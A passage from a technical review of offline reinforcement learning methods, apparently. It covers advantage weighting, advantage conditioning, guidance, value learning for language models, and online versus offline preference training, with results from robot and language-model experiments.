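where b sets the size of the adjustment. This improved on the original policy in many of the eight tasks tested, although the critic had never been trained on the situations the policy reached.

### Labelling actions instead of weighting them

Policy gradients are harder to use with large robot models. Many generate a movement by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps and gives no convenient formula for the action's probability. Weighted imitation still works with such models, but Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) object in *π∗0.6* that it throws away much of the data, or gives it so little weight that the effect is nearly the same.

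Their alternative, *advantage conditioning*, weights every training example equally but adds a label to the input. The label is "Advantage: positive" for actions whose estimated advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. When the robot runs, the label is always positive.

With an exact fit, conditioning on the positive label would give the same policy as discarding the negative examples. In the three-action example, the average reward is 0.70, so B and C are positive. Either policy would choose B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an average reward of 1.4. Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from how the network generalises. A failed attempt to fold a shirt still shows how cloth looks and moves, which may help the model on successful attempts.

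Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, first trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They also trained a value network to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. For each task, they then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, ran it on robots, and had people record whether each attempt succeeded. Sometimes an operator took over to correct a mistake, and these corrections always received the positive label. They then retrained both the model and the value network on all the data for the task and repeated the process.

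A model trained with advantage conditioning folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour than models trained on the same robot data with AWR or PPO. AWR had a reasonable success rate but was much slower, and both AWR and PPO struggled to improve on the model as it was before the robot data. PPO was stable only when each update was very small.

This is direct evidence from a real robot against AWR, but it comes from a single task. The AWR version also started from a different model, one pretrained without advantage labels. The shared data, however, came from running the labelled model, which Amin and colleagues think slightly helped the alternatives.

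Much of the improvement came from new attempts, as it had with Peters and Schaal's arms. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot folded about 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour. In box assembly, output fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

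### Choosing the strength after training

With AWR, trying another temperature means training another policy. Frans and colleagues avoid this with *guidance*, a technique from image generation. They train one network on actions labelled good or bad, and hide the label in 10% of the examples so that the network also learns to imitate the data as a whole. At each step of generating an action, they combine two of its outputs:

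output without a label + w × (output with the "good" label − output without a label).

At w = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. Larger values of w push the action further in the direction that separates good actions from typical ones. In theory, the resulting policy is proportional to μ(a|s) f(A)ʷ, where f(A) is proportional to the probability that an action with advantage A receives the "good" label.

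If f is exp(A/β), then f(A)ʷ is exp(wA/β). A guidance strength of w therefore has the same effect as dividing the temperature by w, or as w rounds of repetition in a one-step problem. In the earlier example, where one round moved the average command from 4 to 5, a strength of 3 would move it to 7 without more training. No example dominates the training, but very few examples are near 7, so the network has to extrapolate from the difference between typical and good commands. Amin and colleagues warn that high strengths can push actions to the extremes of their range, and they prefer to adjust the threshold for a positive label instead.

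Frans and colleagues tested guidance on nine simulated tasks and gave every extraction method the same value function from implicit Q-learning. The table shows success rates in per cent. The flexible version of AWR uses a diffusion policy instead of a bell curve.

| Task | AWR | AWR, flexible policy | Policy gradient | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, moving point | 41.7 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
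| Large maze, four-legged robot | 45.0 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 45.0 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 8.3 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 41.7 |
| Arm moving a cube | 40.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 45.8 |
| Button puzzle | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 21.3 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 36.8 |

Guidance had the best average, but it was not the best method on every task. Some differences are uncertain because there were only four random seeds. On the moving-point maze, the standard deviation was about 43 points for both guidance and ordinary AWR. A flexible policy helped AWR a lot on that maze but hurt it on the four-legged robot's maze, so averaging is not AWR's only problem. On eight other tasks with robot arms, guidance averaged 56% and AWR with a flexible policy averaged 46%.

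The policy gradient, which had performed best in Park and colleagues' comparison, came last here. AWR beat it on eight of the nine tasks and tied on the other. Both used the same critic, so its estimates may have been accurate enough to rank recorded actions but not to guide the policy beyond them.

In these experiments, the label recorded only whether the advantage was above zero, which makes the function f either 0 or 1. Raising f to a power then changes nothing, so the strength shouldn't matter in theory, but Frans and colleagues point out that it did in practice. The gain presumably depends on how the network smooths over the boundary between good and bad, which the theory doesn't describe.

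Guidance can also work without a value function when the label is a goal. Imitating actions that later reached a goal amounts to weighting each action by its chance of reaching that goal. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 increased success from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task where an arm moved a cube using camera images. In another maze, the same change lowered success from 46% to 41%.

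### When the label has little effect

A policy trained with a label may not respond to it. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) trained policies with the advantage as a numerical input and found that many barely responded to it. Changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates. A network can reduce most of its imitation loss without using the advantage, and most situations appear with only one action, so the data rarely include a better or worse action for comparison.

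Even a policy that responds perfectly has a problem with numerical labels. If one asks for an advantage of 2, an action with an advantage of 3 is as poor a match as an action with an advantage of 1. Zhou and Levine's solution is to guide the policy using the difference between a high request y₊ and a low request y₋. If the labels contain normally distributed noise with variance σ², the difference between the two log-probabilities is

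[−(y₊ − A)² + (y₋ − A)²] / (2σ²) = A(y₊ − y₋)/σ² + constant.

The squares of A cancel, so higher advantages are always better. With guidance strength w, the target is the same as AWR's, μ(a|s) exp(A/β), where β = σ²/(w(y₊ − y₋)), but no example gets a larger weight.

They also train a separate network for the effect of the label, and add several imagined actions for each recorded situation, which the critic rates. On 26 simulated tasks, the complete method did better overall than weighted imitation, filtering and the guidance method of Frans and colleagues. With the imagined actions, the method again relies partly on the critic's estimates for actions outside the data, although these actions come from an imitation policy and should resemble recorded ones. Choosing the best of many sampled actions did slightly better than the complete method on data from robots pursuing random goals, but worse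 on near-expert demonstrations.

The same weakness appeared on real robots. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that contained many mistakes and retries. These are the success rates over 30 attempts.

| Training method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Text labels in the style of π∗0.6 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
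| More accurate labels, still as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| More accurate labels, fed directly to the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The original style of labelling did not help with the bowls. With 30 attempts per row, chance could explain the differences between neighbouring rows, but not the gap between 50% and 90%. The test shows that how well conditioning works depends heavily on its details. It had no weighted-imitation baseline, so it does not show that weighting would have done worse. Developers still use conditioning, and *ROVE (2026)* applies it to humanoid robots, giving the positive label to the 30% of movements with the highest advantages.

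### Where weighting still does well

Some large robot models are still trained with weighting. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot learned to put a marker in a pouch and zip it, open a paper bag and insert a bottle, and fill a snack bag and close it. The method weights the recorded actions from successful attempts and leaves the policy's inputs unchanged.

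It uses two critics. One estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed, and the other estimates how many steps remain if it does. When success is unlikely, the weight depends mainly on whether an action improves the chance of success, and when success is likely, on whether the action saves time. Before rescaling, each weight lies between 0 and 2, so no single example can dominate. If a person takes over, the outcome counts only towards what the robot does after regaining control, which avoids rewarding the mistake that made help necessary.

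| Method | Pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of demonstrations | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| Weighting, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| Weighting, best result after more rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

In the first phase, with the same budget for new trials, weighting beat a method that kept only actions above an advantage threshold. The critic for speed shortened successful attempts on all three tasks. The final figures are for the best saved versions of the policy, which makes them somewhat optimistic. They also depended on repeated rounds of new attempts, so they don't show what weighting would achieve with a fixed dataset. Fang and colleagues took the threshold from π∗0.6 but left out its labels, so they didn't compare weighting with full advantage conditioning.

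Gao and colleagues also use exponential weights to train vision-language-action models offline. They combine the weights with plain imitation of successful demonstrations, which is meant to keep the movements physically feasible while the weighted term lets the policy depart from the demonstrated paths. Tang and colleagues found that their weighting did slightly better than keeping only the better half of the demonstrations, and they attribute the difference to coverage. Discarding a demonstration also discards the situations in it, and an imperfect critic will discard some good demonstrations.

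## Improving on the data: language models

A language model trained on fixed responses can beat their average for the same reason a robot policy can. In some tasks it can also combine parts of different responses, but not when a reward model scores each finished response once. In that case, a learner that treats every prefix as a separate situation and always takes the best-rated token reproduces the best response in the data.

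Step-by-step reasoning leaves more room to improve on the data. Two solutions may reach the same intermediate result in different words, and a model that treats them as equivalent can begin with the steps of one and finish with the steps of the other. Agents that work over many turns can probably improve the most, because the same web page or customer reply can appear in many conversations.

### What a score for the whole conversation misses

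Suppose a support agent can either suggest the most common fix immediately or first ask which version of the software the customer has. Half of the recorded conversations start each way. Suggesting the common fix immediately worked 60% of the time. The customer's answer is always enough to identify the right fix, but the recorded agents often ignored it and chose the wrong one, so asking first worked 50% of the time.

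| Training | Chance of asking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 55% |
| Imitation of successful conversations only | 45% | 78% |
| Highest value, based on the best recorded continuation | 100% | 100% |

Filtering teaches the model to use the reply to a question, because the agent used the reply in every successful conversation that began with one. But filtering still weights the question by what the recorded agents did after asking it, so the model asks slightly less often than they did.

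*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two common ways of learning values from such data. Monte Carlo regression fits the value of each action to the return that followed it, so asking gets a value of 0.5. ILQL instead uses an expectile, as implicit Q-learning does, and this can bring the value of asking close to 1. Both methods then raise an action's probability exponentially with its value or advantage.

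### Token values from fixed text

ILQL adds an output layer to the language model to predict values. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) object in *Q-SFT* that this layer starts from random weights and doesn't use the token probabilities learned in pretraining. They also attribute value regression's poor results with large networks to targets that change during training. Their method instead stores the values in the token probabilities.

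It trains two copies of the model. The first imitates the recorded tokens and so estimates the data policy μ. The second trains on each recorded token with a weight w between 0 and 1, and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over all the other tokens. Its probability p for a recorded token then settles near w × μ. The weight is an estimate of the return,

w = r + γ × (largest value of p(a′|s′)/μ(a′|s′) over next tokens a′),

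where r is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor. Dividing by μ recovers the value. If the data policy writes a token half of the time and the token's value is 0.8, p is about 0.4 and the ratio is 0.8 again. The scheme requires returns between 0 and 1, which suits tasks that end in success or failure.

When generating text, the model chooses tokens in proportion to μ(a|s) exp(b × p(a|s)), where b is an inverse temperature. This is the usual exponential form, except that p understates the value of rare tokens. A token that the data policy writes 5% of the time has a p of about 0.05 even if its value is 1, so the exponent favours a common token worth 0.8. This keeps the policy close to the data but makes good, rare tokens hard to learn.

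Hong and colleagues tested the method on three language games with 345-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. The model loses a point for each wrong guess in Wordle and for each question in twenty questions.

| Game | Average in the data | Plain imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | −4.12 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty questions | −17.3 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Chess | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

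Using learned values shortened games by about two guesses in Wordle and four questions in Twenty Questions. In chess, no method matched the average performance in the recorded games. On a simulated shopping site, Q-SFT scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for plain imitation and 0.57 for an earlier value-based method.

On household tasks, Q-SFT did better than plain imitation and ILQL but probably worse than its own training data. These experiments used a larger model that also takes images. Averaged over six types of task, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time, plain imitation 14% and ILQL about 10%. The recorded attempts in the training data, which came from a prompted GPT-3.5, had succeeded 34% of the time, though the mix of tasks may differ between these figures.

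The same method, Q-SFT, did far better on a simulated robot arm. It learned from recordings of scripted policies that succeeded in roughly 40% of attempts. Q-SFT picked up objects in 94% of its trials and placed them in 64%, compared with 44% and 32% for plain imitation. One possible reason is that similar arm positions recur throughout the 300,000 attempts, which makes it easier to join parts of different attempts than it is with text.

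Hong and colleagues argue that filtering, which means fine-tuning on only the best attempts, wastes what a model could learn from the rest, but they did not test filtering. Their results therefore show that learned values can beat plain imitation, but not whether they can beat filtering. In the support example, filtering alone closed about half of the gap between plain imitation and the best policy.

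Later work mostly uses values to correct an imitating model rather than to replace it. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) learned action values from a fixed set of mathematics solutions, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the model chose tokens by value alone, it often repeated itself endlessly. Using the values to refine a policy first trained by imitation worked better, and outperformed imitation alone on every tested mixture of expert and imperfect solutions. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) uses a value estimate to mask the poor steps in recorded attempts and imitates the rest, much as critic-regularized regression does on robots.

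Treating a whole utterance as one action, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) does, also makes value learning easier, because errors can spread through far fewer steps. Some developers avoid learned values altogether. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), on training code models offline, uses a policy gradient because earlier researchers had found text generation unstable when it relied on a value layer.

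### Training on downvoted replies

For responses with a single score, the most favourable evidence comes from Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*. Their method, A-LoL, starts from the slope of the average reward as the policy changes. Written as an average over recorded responses, it is

average of r(x, y) × [π(y|x)/ref(y|x)] × (slope of log π(y|x)).

The reference model here is a copy fine-tuned on the dataset, so it stands in for the data policy. The ratio in the middle is the one that Mukherjee and colleagues replaced with a lower bound. A-LoL keeps the ratio but clips it, because training was unstable otherwise. It also replaces the reward with the advantage and discards every response with a negative advantage. The weight is therefore

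(r − V(x)) × clip(π(y|x)/ref(y|x), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) if r is above V(x), and 0 otherwise,

where ε limits how far the ratio can move from 1. A small network on top of the frozen reference model estimates V(x), the average reward of the reference model's responses to prompt x. To train it, Baheti and colleagues had the reference model answer a set of validation prompts and scored the answers. The policy itself trains only on recorded responses. Training also draws examples in proportion to their advantage and then multiplies by the advantage again, so a response with twice the advantage of another counts about four times as much, before the ratio comes in.

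The best-known test used replies from Reddit. One dataset had 88,000 replies with at least 66 net upvotes, and the other had 87,000 replies with at least 6 net downvotes. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likelihood of upvotes and variety of wording. The table gives the average reward of each model's replies to test comments.

| Training method | Upvoted data | Downvoted data |
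|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation (the starting model) | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Weights equal to the reward | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL without the ratio | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL with a separate ratio for each token | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty instead of the ratio | 3.18 | 3.18 |

A-LoL discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones, and the best model trained on downvoted replies scored within 0.10 of the best one trained on upvoted replies. But the gap was only 0.06 before A-LoL began. The reward didn't directly use human votes, and the two datasets apparently had similar automatic scores. A more informative comparison is with further plain imitation of the upvoted replies, which reached only 2.95, less than A-LoL reached by selecting from the downvoted ones.

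Most of the gain came from subtracting V(x) from the reward and discarding examples whose reward was below V(x). Weighting by the raw reward did little, probably because most rewards were close to 3, which made the weights nearly equal. The basic form of the ratio added nothing, and the token-by-token form helped more on the upvoted data than on the downvoted data.

Baheti and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogues in which people had marked the better of two responses. A-LoL used only the preferred responses and discarded about a third of them. A larger reward model gave the preferred responses in the test set an average score of 50.3. Plain imitation of such responses averaged 51.9, A-LoL 57.3 and DPO 58.6. Human judges found A-LoL's answers more helpful than the recorded preferred ones in 54% of comparisons and less helpful in 31%. For DPO the figures were 48%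 and 43%. The A-LoL model had clearly improved on the average preferred response, though the test did not compare it with the best ones.

In the same experiment, PPO, the only online method, averaged 48.0, and the model trained with it gave very short answers. Online training does better in most later comparisons, so these results probably reflect a poor setup.

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good offline result is still an advantage after online training. They fine-tuned models with many different losses and then gave them identical online reinforcement learning. The ranking of the losses changed considerably. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the loss with the best offline score led to the worst final result. Their own method, PEAR, uses the same kind of ratio as A-LoL. In one version,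 a recorded token counts less if the model being trained would be unlikely to continue as the recording does. After online training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles if it had started with PEAR and 13.1% if it had started with ordinary fine-tuning. The limits of training on fixed data are therefore a poor guide to how good a model can become once it learns from its own attempts.

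### Why online training usually wins

Online training has an advantage when a program can check each answer, because every check adds information. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, a student model worked through olympiad mathematics problems in dialogue with a teacher model that had the answers. Online reinforcement learning improved the student's use of feedback much more than one round of fine-tuning on successful dialogues did.

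Online training also does better when the reward model has learned only from the recorded preference pairs, which is harder to explain. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to explain it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training, so that only the source of the responses differed. On four public datasets, online training gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also better, even though they searched more widely for good settings for offline training.

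Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap. The recorded responses might have been too similar to one another, or too poor. The offline policy might have been less accurate than a separate preference model at telling better responses from worse ones. The problem might also have been a loss that compares two responses, or the small size of the models. None of these explained the gap convincingly. Offline policies ranked recorded pairs better than online ones did, yet wrote worse responses. Producing the dataset with a model close to the one that training started from did help, and Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling was essential.

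*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) tries to explain which parts of a fine-tuning method matter. It describes both on-policy sampling and losses that lower the probability of bad responses as "mode-seeking", meaning that they can concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses instead of covering the whole target distribution. Weighted imitation with positive weights on a fixed dataset uses neither. It minimises the forward KL divergence from the target to the policy, which heavily penalises a policy for giving very little probability to any response the target includes.

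Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes should be equally good under ideal conditions, and ran experiments on summarising Reddit posts to find out why they differ in practice. They used DPO both online and offline, with the same settings. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model fitted to the recorded pairs picked the best and the worst to form a new pair. Online training's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the preference data.

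Two of their tests count against rival explanations. Nearly tripling the amount of online training data made almost no difference, though it should have helped if new responses merely made the search for a good policy easier. In the other test, every recorded summary came from the same starting model, and online training still improved an offline-trained model. Such narrow data should have removed the advantage of reward models if it came from their ability to learn from more varied data.

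Swamy and colleagues argue that online training's lead exists because judging is easier to learn than writing. If so, the lead should disappear when judging is no simpler. In their tests, online training gained about 1 point when the summaries had only two words. It gained nothing when the reward was the number of words shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary, since anyone who knew that reward would also know what to write.

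Neither test is decisive. The first test used two-word summaries, and there are far fewer plausible ones than there are long summaries, so the recorded pairs probably covered most of what the model would write. An explanation based on coverage therefore also predicts a small gap. In the second test, a reward model that couldn't predict the human-written summary would label new responses badly, so any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model would predict the same result.

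Zhang and colleagues separated the two factors more directly in their controlled comparison of offline and iterative DPO. They call the reward model's predictions an *explicit* preference model, and the preferences implied by a DPO-trained policy an *implicit* one. Both started from the same fine-tuned model. Their method, DP3O, trains the policy on the recorded responses but partly replaces the all-or-nothing preference labels with the explicit model's probabilities. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implied rewards, but if the target is a 60% chance that one response is better, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

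The table gives win rates in per cent for the model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Training | Against the starting model | Against recorded preferred responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6 | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but it closed only about half of the average gap. It came closest in comparisons with the starting model. Comparisons with the recorded preferred responses are a better measure of improving on the data, and in those it closed 40% of the gap. Results fell when the researchers replaced the explicit model's probabilities with an implicit model's, so the choice of judge mattered.

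They also found a reason the explicit model learns preferences better. When they flipped the recorded judgments at random, the implicit model could memorise the meaningless judgments, but the explicit model could not. The explicit model reduces each response to a single number through one small layer, whereas the implicit model adds up a term for every token, so it can fit noise much more easily.

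An accurate preference model matters even more when the policy trains on new responses. With 30% of the preference judgments reversed, iterative DPO's average win rate was 54.4%, below DP3O's 59.6%. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while DP3O scored 39.9% and ordinary DPO 37.6%. Each round of new responses gave the policy another chance to exploit a preference model barely better than guessing.

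The explanations seem to conflict over whether ranking responses more accurately leads to writing better ones, but the findings behind them can both be true. Tang and colleagues found little relation between how accurately a policy ranked pairs and how well it wrote. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately were better at choosing the best of many summaries. A policy can rank every recorded pair correctly while shifting probability to bad responses outside the data, as the runaway policy did in the earlier three-response example. A reward model only has to choose among responses that another policy has written.

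Researchers disagree about whether the new responses are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues doubt it, since the responses add nothing to the recorded judgments. But new responses do show what the current policy is likely to write, which a fixed dataset cannot track as the policy changes. A better judge labels each pair more accurately, and new responses let training use those labels on what the policy is now likely to write. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with both effects, although they don't measure exactly how much each contributes. Iterative DPO also selects the most extreme pairs from several responses, which DP3O cannot do.

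### Weighted imitation in rounds

The best examples in a fixed dataset generally limit what offline training can achieve, according to *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which trains a mathematics model on responses sampled once in advance. A new dataset can raise that limit. On robots, this means running the improved policy to collect more experience, as *OVOGO* (2026) describes for vision-language-action models. A language model can easily write new responses after every update, so weighted imitation can run in rounds, as it did in Peters and Schaal's original work.

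He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, designed a method for doing this. In each round, the current model π_t writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or a larger language model scores them, and training imitates them with weights. To keep the changes from multiplying between rounds, the problem that Zhu and colleagues saw in AWR, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) uses two penalties, α times the KL divergence from the fixed reference model and β times the divergence from π_t. The weight of a response becomes

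(ref(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A(x, y)/(α+β)).

The first factor gives less weight to responses that have become much more probable than under the reference model. The second is the usual advantage weight.

With exact fits and a fixed reward scale, the first factor stops the policy from sharpening forever. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

ref(y|x) exp[(r/α)(1 − (β/(α+β))^k)].

As k grows, this approaches ref(y|x) exp(r/α), the best policy under the reference penalty alone. In the earlier example with three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, and α = β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.03 after one round and 1.20 after two, then levels off at 1.35. Without the reference penalty, it would keep rising towards 2. That would be better if the rewards were correct, but much riskier if a reward model had overrated the third action.

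In practice, DAR acts more like filtering than its formula suggests. He et al. rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 and cap the weights at 20. On a helpfulness task, they got the best results with α + β = 0.05. At that setting, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, unless the first factor lowers its weight. A response the same distance below average has a weight of about 0.05. Most responses therefore get either the maximum weight or almost none. The rescaling also means that the policy need not level off where the formula predicts.

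He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks using scores from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before training. These are the win rates in per cent.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| RLOO, an online policy-gradient method | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
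| Imitating the best of several new responses | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

DAR had the highest win rate on each task, though its lead over imitating the best response was negligible for summaries. So small a lead is less surprising if DAR's weights are nearly all-or-nothing. Length may partly explain why DAR beat RLOO on summaries, since DAR's averaged 250 characters and RLOO's 162. DAR did limit length compared with imitating the best response, which produced summaries of 409 characters.

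The gap between offline DPO and the other methods doesn't measure the value of new responses alone, because offline DPO learned from recorded human preferences while the online methods received new judgments from a model ten times the size of the one being trained. PPO used new responses, yet it did worse than offline DPO on summaries and helpfulness.

A second experiment used an instruction-tuned model and scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. DAR raised the instruction-tuned model's rating on a test of multi-turn conversation from 8.40 to 8.53 out of 10. RLOO reached 8.50, a difference from DAR well within the margin of error.

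DAR also worked almost as well on the helpfulness task when the model wrote only one response per prompt, with no other response for comparison. When responses come from the current model rather than a fixed dataset, weighting them equally produces no change on average, because the model is being trained to imitate its own responses. Only differences between the weights then change the policy, so even rough weights can improve it.
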